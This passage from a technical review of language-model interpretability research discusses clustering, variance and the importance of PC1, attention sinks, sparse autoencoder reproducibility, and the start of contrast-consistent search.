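Style can also dominate the leading components when content is held constant in other ways. *Sampling Reveals Style* (2026) ran PCA on activations from the model's second-to-last layer for 30 sampled responses to one prompt. The leading components appeared to reflect formality and sarcasm. When PCA was run on embeddings of the same responses from a separate text encoder, the components mainly reflected length and shared vocabulary. A language model named the components, so the labels are somewhat uncertain, but the contrast shows that clusters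 of text embeddings can't substitute for clusters of activations.

### The same text under different instructions

An instruction is part of a prompt's surface, but it also sets the task. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave models the same texts or images under different instructions. For example, Llama-3-8B read 1,920 stories and had to name either the topic or the emotion of each. The activations came from the last token of the input, which can attend to both the instruction and the story.

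The researchers asked how simple a rule could turn the activations under one instruction into those under another. They fitted a series of increasingly flexible maps and tested them on other texts:

1. Adding the same vector to every activation.
2. Rotating or reflecting the whole set and rescaling it uniformly.
3. Stretching it by different amounts along different axes.
4. Applying any linear map plus a constant.
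5. Applying a small neural network.

The first two maps explained much of the change, but they preserve the relative distances between texts and so cannot change which texts cluster together. In a mixed collection, the added vector would separate prompts by instruction, much as a language mean separates languages. The fourth map was the first to nearly reproduce the grouping under the new instruction. That grouping tended to reflect the task, as stories with the same emotion were closer together when the model had to name the emotion. A clustering study can therefore group the same stories by topic or by emotion, depending on the question at the end of the prompt.

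### How to read a cluster score

Cheng and Kriegeskorte measured the grouping with the silhouette score. For each point, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its own group, and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The score is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

averaged over all points. It is close to 1 for compact, well-separated groups, around 0 for overlapping ones, and negative if points tend to be closer to another group than to their own.

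In the worked example from the first section, where language is ±10 and task is ±1, grouping the points by language gives a silhouette score of about 0.95, and grouping them by task gives about 0.09. A category can score this low even when a classifier can read it from the activations, so *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) trains classifiers alongside its clustering.

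The silhouette needs no human labels when the groups come from a clustering algorithm, so it cannot tell us what the groups mean. For that, researchers compare the clusters with labels, often using adjusted mutual information (AMI). Mutual information, $\mathrm{MI}(U,V)$, is the number of bits that knowing an item's cluster tells us about its label. Random clusters also share some information with the labels by luck, so AMI subtracts the amount expected by chance. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026) gives a common version:

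$$\mathrm{AMI}(U,V)=\frac{\mathrm{MI}(U,V)-\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{MI}(U,V)]}{\max\{H(U),H(V)\}-\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{MI}(U,V)]}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of a grouping, which is 1 bit for two equal groups. An AMI of 1 means the clusters and labels match perfectly, and 0 means they match no better than chance.

The maximum AMI depends on the number of clusters and labels. Two equal clusters can carry at most 1 bit, while 28 equally common labels have an entropy of 4.8 bits, so the AMI cannot exceed about 0.21 even if the clusters split the labels cleanly into two halves. With four labels, the maximum would be 0.5. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* uses sets of 28, 7 and 4 labels, so it mainly compares AMI values that use the same label set.

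A fairly high AMI can also come entirely from a nuisance variable. In the worked example, when language and task agree in 90% of cases, the language clusters have an AMI of about 0.53 with the task labels.

AMI also depends on how the researcher obtains the vectors. In *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), clusters of words' input embeddings had an AMI of only about 0.1 with human categories. The match was clearer for residual-stream activations taken while the model processed the word in a short sentence.

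The number of clusters also depends on the analyst's choices. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examined a claim that models' metaphors about time fall into two clusters. On embeddings of 2,150 responses from the original data, one method found five clusters and excluded 10.7% of the responses as noise, while another suggested four. Labels based on the text alone gave one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. Two clusters visible in a plot may not describe the full embedding space well.

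### What tasks cluster by

Du (2026), in *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal*, averaged last-layer activations over all tokens, subtracted the mean of all prompts, and compared groups of questions with known labels, so this was not clustering in the strict sense. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the average for a group of unanswerable questions pointed in a similar direction to the average for answerable factual questions, with cosines of 0.41 and 0.58. The averages for factual and mathematical questions had a cosine of about −0.84. This is negative partly because subtracting the overall mean forces some groups to point away from others.

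Du then built pairs of questions in which changing one element makes the question unanswerable, such as asking for the currency of Atlantis instead of Japan. Across ten factual pairs, the answerable and unanswerable questions did not differ significantly in their distance from the answerable average in any of three models. Du argues that ten pairs were enough because ten maths pairs had shown an effect, but a smaller effect could still have gone undetected, and the measured gap was positive in all three models.

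The 50 maths pairs are an exception to the idea that unanswerable questions group with others of the same form. The unanswerable maths questions had an average cosine distance of 1.04 to 1.06 from the answerable maths average, compared with 0.65 to 0.68 for the answerable ones. In all three models, the same 19 of the 50 unanswerable questions were closer to the factual average than to the maths average, including questions about "the largest prime" and "the last Fibonacci number". Du attributes this to the impossible objects in the questions. Form may explain it at least as well, since a question about the largest prime reads much like one about the largest planet. The gap between answerable and unanswerable maths questions also peaked as early as layers 2 to 5, where a difference in wording would probably show.

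Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*, clustered 22 tasks in nine models. Each task was a single point, described by how far every attention head's activation deviated from its average over tasks. The silhouette was highest for two groups, and all nine models drew the same line, with formal tasks such as matching brackets and simulating algorithms on one side and everything else on the other. A finer split into five groups was also stable, with silhouettes of 0.48 to 0.60:

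- formal and structured tasks;
- completing short texts;
- reading comprehension;
- recalling facts;
- choosing among options.

Hu and Ramachandran interpret these groups as reflecting the demands that tasks make on a model, but layout could explain the groups about equally well. Formal tasks are full of unusual symbols, and reading comprehension tasks include long passages. The easy and hard versions of ARC, a set of school science questions, were grouped together in all nine models, but they share a source and a layout as well as a demand. OpenBookQA, another multiple-choice science test, was grouped with the short completions instead, possibly because many of its questions are sentences to complete. Separating the two explanations would require presenting each task in several layouts.

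### Mathematics by approach

*Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard et al., 2026) comes closer to such a test. Eight models each solved 3,800 problems from five sources. The researchers fed each solution back through the model that wrote it and recorded each module's average activation size over the reasoning tokens. They also multiplied this size by a gradient that measures how much the module's weights affect the prediction of those tokens. They then used k-means to group the resulting vectors into 5 to 12 clusters for each model and source.

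The silhouettes were modest, averaging 0.20. In all 40 combinations of model and source, they were higher than those of 200 random partitions with the same cluster sizes. This test is very easy to pass because k-means forms compact groups, which would score higher than random ones even if the points had no real clusters.

The comparison with topics is better evidence. Of the 225 activation clusters, 37% drew more than 70% of their members from one topic, compared with 82% of clusters based on the words of the same solutions. Agreement with the topics, measured by the adjusted Rand index, was 0.10 for the activations and 0.38 for the words. This index measures whether two groupings put the same pairs together, corrected for chance. Two language models, used as judges, found a specific shared approach, such as checking a finite list of cases, in 82% and 77% of the activation clusters, but in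 only 6% and 11% of control groups drawn from other clusters.

In another experiment, the researchers asked for the same problem to be solved in different ways. For 60% to 96% of problems, depending on the model, the solutions fell into more than one cluster. Paraphrasing the problem left the solution in its original cluster 70% to 84% of the time in seven models, but only 48% in Mistral-7B.

These two percentages are not on the same scale, because each problem had 2.6 approach prompts on average and counted as shifted if even one solution changed cluster. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, paraphrases kept their cluster 72% of the time. If asking for a new approach moved solutions no more often than paraphrasing did, and the moves were independent, up to about 57% of problems would still count as shifted. The observed figure was only slightly higher, at 64%. For Ministral-8B, the same calculation gives 40%,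 against an observed 94%. The effect of approach therefore seems real in some models but doubtful in others.

Even when a change of approach is real, it also changes the layout of the solution. A list of cases looks different from a chain of equations, and the word-based comparison would miss much of that difference.

### Clusters of circuits

The best evidence that tasks form their own clusters comes from circuits, the parts of a model that produce a particular behaviour. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, treated a model as a network of components joined by edges. For each prompt, they estimated how much each edge contributes to the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. They kept the edges that made up 99% of the total contribution, reduced the resulting lists to 20 dimensions with PCA, and clustered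 them with k-means.

In an experiment that mixed prompts from different tasks in three models, every cluster contained a single task. The two tasks in GPT-2 were working out who receives an object in a sentence and continuing a repeated sequence. The prompts formed seven clusters, four for the first task and three for the second. Within the first task, one cluster corresponded to sentences with three people, one to sentences with two, and two to sentences with letters in place of names. The clusters for the second task mixed different variants of that task.

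Rai and colleagues also clustered prompts within tasks. They had found seven pairs of task variants for which neither variant's circuit could explain the model's behaviour on the other. For these pairs, 87% to 100% of the prompts fell into a cluster dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. For pairs where at least one variant's circuit could explain the model's behaviour on the other, the clusters' circuits were not consistently more distinct than those of random groups.

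The clusters matched the tasks here, but each task also had its own kind of text, so the clusters could not show which of the two mattered. The variants suggest that surface form plays a part even in circuits, since some differed only in syntax or in the use of letters for names. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) clustered circuits for individual prompts within a single task and likewise found that they grouped largely by template. The broad template mattered most in GPT-2 Small and the detailed template mattered most in Pythia-160M, while Gemma-2 2B followed neither cleanly.

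The results on tasks are less contradictory than they look, because the studies clustered different things:

| Study | One point stands for | What the vector records | What the groups followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du | A prompt | Average last-layer residual activation | Form, with exceptions in maths |
| Hu and Ramachandran | A task | Each attention head's deviation from its average | Formal or other |
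| Goudarzi and colleagues | A written solution | Size and importance of each module's activations | Approach more than topic |
| Rai and colleagues | A prompt | Edges that affect the answer | Task, and often its variant |

A residual activation includes everything the model has written into it, whether or not this affects the answer. A circuit score counts only what helps separate the right answer from the wrong one, so a large effect of layout can disappear if it favours both answers equally. Hu and Ramachandran averaged over each whole task, which removes the differences between its prompts before clustering. Goudarzi and colleagues recorded sizes without directions, so their method would not detect a difference between algebra and geometry if both moved a module's activations equally far in different directions. Topic could therefore still be prominent in the residual stream.

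Attention heads can also carry a clear description of the task that accounts for little of the overall variance. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found heads whose output describes the task when translated into words with the logit lens. For a prompt about the capital of Japan, some of these heads produce words like "cities".

In one setting, task seems to be one of the factors that dominate residual activations. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) measured how much of the variance remains once the task and the current token are both known. Little remained after a long context, especially in later layers. The result combines the two factors, so the token may account for most of the explained variance. But the unexplained share fell as the context grew, as we would expect if the model was gradually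 inferring the task.

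## Whether large variance means importance to the model

A variance share describes activations without showing what the model does with them. Experiments that edit running models give good reason to reject the assumption that the directions with the most variance matter most to the model. Lampinen and colleagues point out that PCA, regression and most methods for comparing networks rely on this assumption by treating variance as a proxy for importance. The experiments also give good reason to reject the opposite assumption about nuisance factors, that a large direction unrelated to the task is noise and the model would work as well without it.

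### Deleting the largest direction

Delisle and Tan edited PC1 at a middle layer of eight models while the models processed Wikipedia text. One edit set every token's PC1 coordinate to the average over all tokens. Another set it to the average over tokens at the same position in the text. For comparison, they removed PC2 or a random direction. The loss in the table is the average of −log *p*, in nats, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. A loss of $L$ nats corresponds to a perplexity of $e^L$.

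| Model | Unedited | PC1 at overall mean | PC1 at position mean | PC2 removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 | 4.22 | 3.94 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.98 | 4.20 | 4.05 | 4.00 | 3.99 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.15 | 3.69 | 3.29 | 3.17 | 3.16 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 3.38 | 3.27 | 3.05 | 2.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 | 2.75 | 2.60 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 | 2.58 | 2.59 |
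| Gemma-2-2B | 3.00 | 3.19 | 3.01 | 2.98 | 3.01 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.76 | 3.09 | 2.76 | 2.67 | 2.76 |

Fixing PC1 at its overall mean raises perplexity from 13 to about 4,600 in Qwen and from 13 to 100 in Llama, so PC1 is not noise.

The comparison with a random direction is weaker evidence than it looks. In Qwen, PC1 has 99.9% of the variance, while a random direction has on average 1/3,584 of it, because the activations have 3,584 coordinates. The PC1 edit therefore moves activations about 3,600 times as far in squared distance, and an edit of that size might do damage in any direction. The PC2 results show more clearly that damage does not depend on variance alone. In GPT-2, PC1 has 96.7% of the variance, so PC2 has at most 3.3%, yet removing PC2 does over a third as much damage as fixing PC1. In Gemma-2-9B, removing PC2 slightly improves the predictions.

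The position means undo nearly all the damage in GPT-2, Llama and the Gemma models, but only 68% of it in Qwen and between 26% and 74% in the Pythia models. This is probably because Qwen and Pythia also have extreme tokens later in the text, at positions that vary between texts. The mean for the twelfth position, for example, then combines a few extreme tokens with many ordinary ones and doesn't closely match either kind.

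Llama's full recovery was partly guaranteed. Its BOS token is the same in every text and attends only to itself, so its PC1 coordinate never varies and already equals its position mean. GPT-2 is a better test because its first token is an ordinary token that differs between texts. Replacing every token's PC1 coordinate with its position mean in GPT-2 raises the loss by only 0.004 nats.

### Essential but uninformative

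Fixing PC1 at its overall mean probably does damage mostly by removing attention sinks. Suppose a head gives the sink token a score of 5 and ten irrelevant tokens a score of 0. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so the sink gets 94% and the other ten share 6%. Once every token has the same PC1 coordinate, the sink no longer stands out. If its score falls to 0, the ten irrelevant tokens share 91%, and the head adds about 14 times as much of their value vectors as before.

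The edit also shifts the ordinary tokens, which may cause some of the damage. In Llama, about one token in 78 is extreme, and the variance shares imply a shift of about 0.6 times an ordinary token's typical distance from the centre.

In another experiment, Delisle and Tan removed the PC1 direction from the output of the early MLPs that write it. For the MLP in Llama's second layer, this raised the loss from 2.60 to 10.91 nats, close to the 11.8 nats of guessing at random among the model's roughly 128,000 tokens. Restoring the original PC1 coordinate at the middle layer lowered the loss only to 10.82. The layers in between had already run without the extreme value and had presumably altered every token in ways that restoring one coordinate cannot undo. The MLP in Qwen's fourth layer gave similar results, with a loss of 10.11 nats after removing PC1 and 10.38 after restoring it. In GPT-2 and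 the Gemma models, removing PC1 from a single early MLP changed the loss by less than 0.02 nats, perhaps because other parts of those models write the same direction.

These models depend heavily on PC1, but it contains almost no information about what a text says. On the earlier sentiment, news and emotion tasks, Delisle and Tan's probes had an average accuracy of 79% to 86% with full activations, depending on the model, and removing PC1 changed this by less than 0.2 percentage points. Probes using only PC1 had an accuracy of 38% to 40%, compared with about 35% for guessing. This small advantage may come from text length, since the probes used averages over up to 64 tokens.

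In seven of the eight models, PC1 explained less than 2% of the variation in how much next-layer attention a token gives to the first token. This makes sense if PC1 marks the token that receives the attention, because the amount it receives from the other tokens depends on their own queries. PC1 was better at predicting surprisal (how unlikely the actual next token was under the model), with an R² of 0.32 in Llama. This is probably because PC1 marks the BOS token, after which the model must predict the first word without any context.

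A direction can be essential to the model yet carry no information about a text's content. A coordinate carries such information only if its value differs between texts, whereas deleting it gives it a value that never occurs in normal use. For example, if a coordinate is 400 on the first token of every text, that value can't distinguish one text from another. But the later layers were trained with it and may fail if it changes to 5.

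### Swapping nuisance components between inputs

Another way to test whether nuisance directions matter is to swap the activations' components along them between two inputs. In *Invariant Features in Language Models*, Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) found that this had a fairly small effect on the outputs of nine models. They used 1,400 sentences, each with 20 paraphrases and 20 variants with a different meaning. They found the directions with half of these variants and tested them with the other half.

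For each variant, the researchers subtracted the original sentence's last-token activation from the variant's to get a displacement $\Delta$. They averaged $\Delta\Delta^T$ over paraphrases to get a matrix $S_p$, and over changes of meaning to get $S_m$. They then looked for directions $v$ with a large ratio

$$\lambda(v)=\frac{v^T S_m v}{v^T(S_p+\epsilon I)v}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A direction scores highly if changes of meaning move activations along it much more than paraphrases do. The top directions, 32 in the main version, span what they call the invariant component, and everything else is the nuisance component.

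Next, they combined one component of a sentence's last-token activation with the other component from a donor sentence and let the model continue from there. They measured the effect as the KL divergence between the old and new next-token probabilities, which is 0 when the two are identical. The table gives the range across models.

| Donor sentence | Nuisance component swapped | Invariant component swapped |
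|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.12–0.15 | 0.03–0.05 |
| Variant with a different meaning | 0.11–0.14 | 0.34–0.43 |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.01–0.11 | 0.97–0.99 |

Swapping the nuisance component changes the output far less than swapping the invariant component when the donor is an unrelated sentence, but has about three times the effect when the donor is a paraphrase. Dasgupta and colleagues call these shifts non-negligible and suggest that the nuisance component retains some meaning. Oddly, nuisance swaps have less effect with unrelated sentences than with paraphrases, though an unrelated sentence should differ at least as much in wording.

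These results may seem to conflict with the damage from deleting PC1, but "nuisance" here does not mean "large". Suppose that last-token activations have three coordinates and that the researcher keeps one invariant direction:

| Coordinate | Mean squared change, paraphrase | Mean squared change, new meaning | λ | Component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 100 | 100 | 1 | Nuisance |
| Meaning | 0.01 | 1 | about 100 | Invariant |
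| Sink direction | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nuisance |

The method ignores size, so the nuisance component includes both the largest coordinate and one that does not vary. In the real models, Dasgupta and colleagues compared the average activations of different groups of sentences and found that only 1% to 2% of the squared distance between them lay in the nuisance component, although it has nearly all the dimensions. The share is probably higher for individual sentences, but swapping the nuisance component between unrelated sentences may still not move the activation very far. That would explain the swap's small effect without showing that large directions are unimportant.

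The swaps also leave attention sinks intact, because they change only the last token and the extreme values that sinks depend on are mostly on earlier tokens. Ordinary last tokens have similar PC1 coordinates, so a swap replaces one normal value with another, much as the position means did in Llama. But fixing PC1 at its overall mean gives the sink token an abnormal value, which disrupts the tokens that attend to it.

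### Equal use, unequal variance

The toy network described in the first section is a more direct test of the link between variance and importance, because its two features are equally important by design. The network has a separate output for each feature and computes both perfectly, yet Lampinen and colleagues found that the easy feature had about ten times the variance of the hard one.

A feature with little variance can affect its output as strongly as one with large variance, because the last layer, like a probe, can give it a large weight. To confirm that the network used both features, the researchers took the difference between a feature's two class means and added multiples of it to the activations. This could reverse all the network's answers about that feature without changing its answers about the other, unless the change along the hard feature's direction was extremely large.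 The hard feature had less variance, and reversing the answers about it took a much smaller change.

The difference in variance partly reflects the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, and that feature's variance kept growing long after accuracy on it was perfect, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. Training on the hard feature before the easy one narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still had more variance.

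A network can also represent a hard feature in several ways. To determine whether exactly one of X and Y is true, it can compute "at least one, but not both" or "X without Y, or Y without X", and each requires different intermediate results. Some of the variance may belong to these results instead of the final answer, so the researchers measured the variance explained by every combination of the inputs relevant to the hard feature. This alone left a large gap. The gap disappeared when they also trained the network on the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature was slightly ahead.

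A feature present in 10% of examples also explained less of the variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%, though the network learned both perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that rare features in effect receive fewer training updates. But part of the difference follows from how variance is calculated. As with extreme tokens, a group's contribution to the variance is proportional to $f(1-f)$, where $f$ is its share of the examples, so even with equal gaps between the class means, the rare feature would have only 36% as much variance as the common one.

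Small transformers showed similar biases. In one experiment, they read strings of letters and answered several questions about each string. The features they reported earlier in the output generally had more variance. In another experiment, they read English sentences generated from an artificial grammar. Sentence structure explained the most variance at the end of the encoder, the part that reads the input. Just before the output, features with many possible answers, such as which noun was the subject, explained the most variance, while whether that noun was singular or plural explained much less.

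Simple features do not always get more variance. Some image networks with residual connections gave more variance to an object's shape than to its colour, although shape was harder to learn. The toy network gave slightly more variance to the hard feature under one combination of training settings. The experiments do show that a network can use two features equally and still give one more variance. But all of these networks were small and learned from labels, so the results are not enough to predict how a large language model will divide its variance.

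The bias can also mislead comparisons between networks. Representational similarity analysis measures whether pairs of inputs that are close together in one network are also close together in another. By this measure, networks trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one, and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Networks trained on the same hard feature did not look particularly similar to each other.

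Variance is still worth considering. Lampinen and colleagues note in their 2025 follow-up that the toy network has only two outputs, so at most two dimensions of its next-to-last layer can affect its behaviour. The rest are irrelevant, including many with little variance. Causal tests help identify the relevant dimensions, but only among the directions researchers choose to test, and researchers often choose those directions using PCA or clustering.

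### Features that are active on many tokens

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide other candidates to test. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun and colleagues examined features active on more than 10% of tokens, which some researchers had suspected were artefacts of SAE training. They removed the directions of these dense features from the activations at the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. A new SAE trained on what was left learned far fewer dense features than the original. Removing an equal number of less active features did not have this effect, so the dense features seem to reflect something in the activations themselves.

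Some dense features track position, as described earlier. Others respond to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs rather than words like "the" and "in". At the last layer, about a fifth of the dense features raise or lower the scores of possible next tokens that begin with a particular letter.

Another group of dense features has little direct effect on the next token, so it could be mistaken for noise. The model multiplies its final activation by a matrix to get a score for every token, and some directions hardly change any score. Features aligned with the ten weakest directions made up 40% of the dense features at the last layer. They can still affect the output through the final normalization, which divides the activation by its overall size. If a large component in a weak direction doubles that size, every score is halved. For two tokens whose scores differ by 4, this lowers the probability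 of the more likely one from 98% to 88%.

Experiments support this explanation for some of these features. Removing one feature's direction changed the entropy of the model's predictions much more than removing randomly chosen features did. Keeping the normalization's scaling factor fixed made this effect much smaller. Other features in the group had little effect on entropy.

In the middle layers, some dense features come in pairs with opposite directions and seem to track the current subject. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Pushing activations along such a direction often steered the model's continuation towards the subject that the feature had marked in that text. To test this, a language model compared the continuations with passages where each feature of the pair had been active. It could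 not decide which feature's passages matched better in 2% to 5% of cases when the passages came from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Such a direction can be meaningful within each text even if it has no consistent meaning across a corpus, so a probe trained on the whole corpus could easily miss it.

These results are better evidence about what the model uses than about variance, because a feature can be active often but only weakly. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features. Only one pair of dense features was consistently close to PC1, and it was not readily interpretable. That pair probably does not mark BOS tokens, because these SAEs exclude them, according to Delisle and Tan.

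## How unsupervised methods return the largest factor

PCA and k-means return the largest factor in a dataset by design. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and contrast-consistent search often do much the same, although SAEs are meant to break activations into meaningful features and contrast-consistent search is meant to find the direction that separates true statements from false ones. Neither method uses labels, so nothing in the training favours the factor a researcher cares about over a larger one.

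### What "99.96% of variance explained" leaves out

An SAE rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of learned directions. If $x$ is an activation minus the overall mean, a TopK SAE computes (leaving out a constant vector)

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b)\big),\qquad \hat x=\sum_j z_j d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is the direction of one feature, with length 1, and $z_j$ is that feature's strength on this token. ReLU sets negative strengths to zero, and TopK keeps only the largest ones, 64 per token in most of Delisle and Tan's experiments. Training minimises the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat x$. Researchers then report the fraction of variance left unexplained,

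$$U=\frac{\sum\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert x\rVert^2}$$

or its complement, the variance explained.

The reconstruction error has a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it, and by Pythagoras's theorem their squared lengths add up. Let $w$ be PC1's variance share, $U_1$ the unexplained fraction of the variance along PC1, and $U_{\text{rest}}$ the unexplained fraction of all other variance. Then

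$$U=w\,U_1+(1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

In practice, SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, so $U_1$ is close to zero and

$$U_{\text{rest}}\approx\frac{U}{1-w}$$

If $w = 0.999$, the reported figure understates the error outside PC1 by a factor of 1,000, so an SAE that explains 99.97% of the total variance leaves 30% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. An SAE that reproduced only PC1 would be useless but would still explain 99.9% of the total.

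Delisle and Tan measured both kinds of error on 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, and the approximation was accurate to within 0.2%.

| Model | Unexplained, all variance | Unexplained outside PC1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.04% | 33.0% | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 0.44% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.83% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.7% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.7% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

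Qwen's SAE is the best in the table by the usual score, with 180 times less unexplained variance than Gemma-2-9B's, but it is the worst at explaining the variance outside PC1.

The training loss has the same weighting as the score, so this weighting also affects what the SAE learns. On tokens with massive activations, the SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen used about 63 of their 64 active features for directions that overlap with PC1, which left almost nothing for the rest of the activation. In Qwen, the squared error outside PC1 was 18 times as large on these tokens as on ordinary ones.

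### Important features that a second run does not find

A common way to test how much an SAE feature matters to the model is to set its strength to zero, pass the altered reconstruction to the later layers, and measure how much the model's loss rises. One would expect the most important features to be the most reproducible, since the model and the data should determine them most firmly. Delisle and Tan checked this by training several SAEs on the same activations from different random starts. When comparing two SAEs, they counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity with some feature in the other was at least 0.7.

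On GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. Four other models with a dominant PC1 gave similar results. Only the features at the top of the ranking matched this poorly. Among GPT-2's 300 most important features, 60% had a match, compared with 47% for the whole SAE.

Most features without a match in another run partly overlap with PC1. Delisle and Tan call these features tiles, because several together cover PC1. Each model has between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of its features. At most 2.6% of a model's tiles recur in another run. Features with almost no overlap recur at the normal rate, and so do the rare features that point nearly along PC1, which turned up in every run.

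Tiles differ between runs because there are infinitely many ways to build a single direction out of others. Let $v$ be the direction of PC1 and $u$ any direction at right angles to it. Take two features

$$d_+=\cos\theta\,v+\sin\theta\,u,\qquad d_-=\cos\theta\,v-\sin\theta\,u$$

and give each the strength $a/(2\cos\theta)$. The $u$ parts cancel, and the sum is exactly $a\,v$. This works for every angle $\theta$ below 90 degrees and every choice of $u$, and the training loss has no reason to prefer one solution over another. If $\cos\theta = 0.3$ and a second run uses a different $u$ at right angles to the first, the features of the two runs have a cosine similarity of at most 0.09 in absolute value, far below the threshold of 0.7.

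The same construction explains why tiles look so important, because removing one feature of the pair can cause a larger error than removing both. Removing both leaves a squared error of $a^2$, because PC1 is gone. Removing only one leaves $a^2/(4\cos^2\theta)$, or $2.8a^2$ in the example, and nine-tenths of that error lies along $u$, where the original activation had no component.

Real tiles come in larger groups but behave the same way. In Qwen, Delisle and Tan removed each of the 50 most important features separately and added up the rises in loss. The total was 0.28 nats when they removed only the parts along PC1, and 5.07 when they removed only the parts outside it. When they removed all 50 features at once, the order reversed, to 4.43 nats for the parts along PC1 and 1.98 for the rest, as we would expect if the parts outside PC1 mostly cancel each other. The pattern is weaker in Llama-3.1-8B,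 where the parts outside PC1 account for 71% of the damage from separate removals, compared with 92% in Qwen.

In GPT-2, the unstable features rank high mainly because of one prediction per text, the one made at the first token. When Delisle and Tan excluded that prediction and reranked the same SAEs' features, the shared proportion of the top 50 rose from 5.5% to 70%.

### Keeping PC1 out of the autoencoder

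Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to subtract each activation's PC1 component, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back before passing the reconstruction to the model. The model still receives the direction its attention sinks depend on, but the SAE no longer has to reconstruct it.

The bypass raised the shared proportion of the top 50 features from a range of 4% to 39.5% to a range of 73% to 99.5% in the models where important features had been less reproducible than average. The error outside PC1 fell in all nine models measured, by 34% in Qwen and by 1% to 5% in the others. Replacing Qwen's activations with the SAE's reconstructions raised the model's loss by 0.115 nats without the bypass and by 0.065 nats with it. The comparison slightly favours the bypass because it stores PC1's value in addition to the 64 feature strengths. With 63 features plus PC1, Qwen kept 99% of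 the improvement, and three other models kept 68% to 80%.

A simpler remedy is to leave the SAE unchanged and remove the features that overlap with PC1 from the importance ranking. This raised the shared proportion to between 77.5% and 96%, about as much as retraining did, but it does not improve the reconstruction.

Neither remedy makes SAEs reproducible in general. With the bypass, 44% to 68% of all features recur in a second run, about the same as without it. The bypass also changes the average accuracy of probes that classify texts from 20 SAE features by less than a percentage point in every model.

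The problem doesn't arise in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, where 87% and 92% of the top 50 features recurred without any correction, compared with 58% of all features. PC1 is less dominant in these models, but that may not fully explain the difference. Pythia-70M's PC1 has only a slightly larger share than Gemma-2-2B's, yet just 47.5% of that model's top features recurred.

SAEs trained with an L1 penalty also avoid the problem. This penalty adds the sum of the feature strengths to the training loss. In the two-feature example, the strengths add up to $a/\cos\theta$, or $3.3a$, whereas a single feature along PC1 has a strength of only $a$. The penalty therefore breaks the tie in favor of the single feature. Adding it to TopK SAEs for GPT-2 raised the shared proportion of the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction error. SAEs that used an L1 penalty instead of TopK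 reached 95% to 100% in all eight models tested.

The penalty did not, however, replace the tiles with one feature along PC1. The number of GPT-2 features with a partial overlap grew from 65 to about 1,300, and they still made up 73% of the top 50, but separate runs now found the same features. The penalty is also sensitive to training settings. In another series of GPT-2 runs where these differed slightly, the same strength of penalty switched off nearly every feature. The SAE still explained about 95% of the total variance, but none of the variance outside PC1.

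How much this affects published SAEs depends on how their developers prepared the activations. For Qwen Scope, a collection released in 2026, error outside PC1 is typically 99 times the total error when tokens with extreme norms are included. Its developers left those tokens out during training, and when Delisle and Tan did the same in their evaluation, the ratio fell to about 1.03. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, which rescale every token, also have a ratio of 1.03 on the rescaled activations. For Gemma Scope 2, the ratio is about 2.1. The extreme figures for Qwen-2.5-7B therefore apply to SAEs trained on raw activations, a practice many developers already avoid.

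### Searching for truth without labels

An SAE returns thousands of features, so one that explains little variance may be among them, but contrast-consistent search (CCS) returns only one direction. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed CCS in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* as a way to find out whether a model represents a statement as true, even if the model's output is false and no human knows the right answer.

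CCS starts with contrast pairs. For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", the researcher makes one text that ends in "Yes", $x^+$, and one that ends in "No", $x^-$, and records the activation of each text's last token. A linear probe followed by a sigmoid turns each activation into a number $p$ between 0 and 1, which should be the probability that the text is true. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

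$$L_{\text{consistency}}=\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}}=\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

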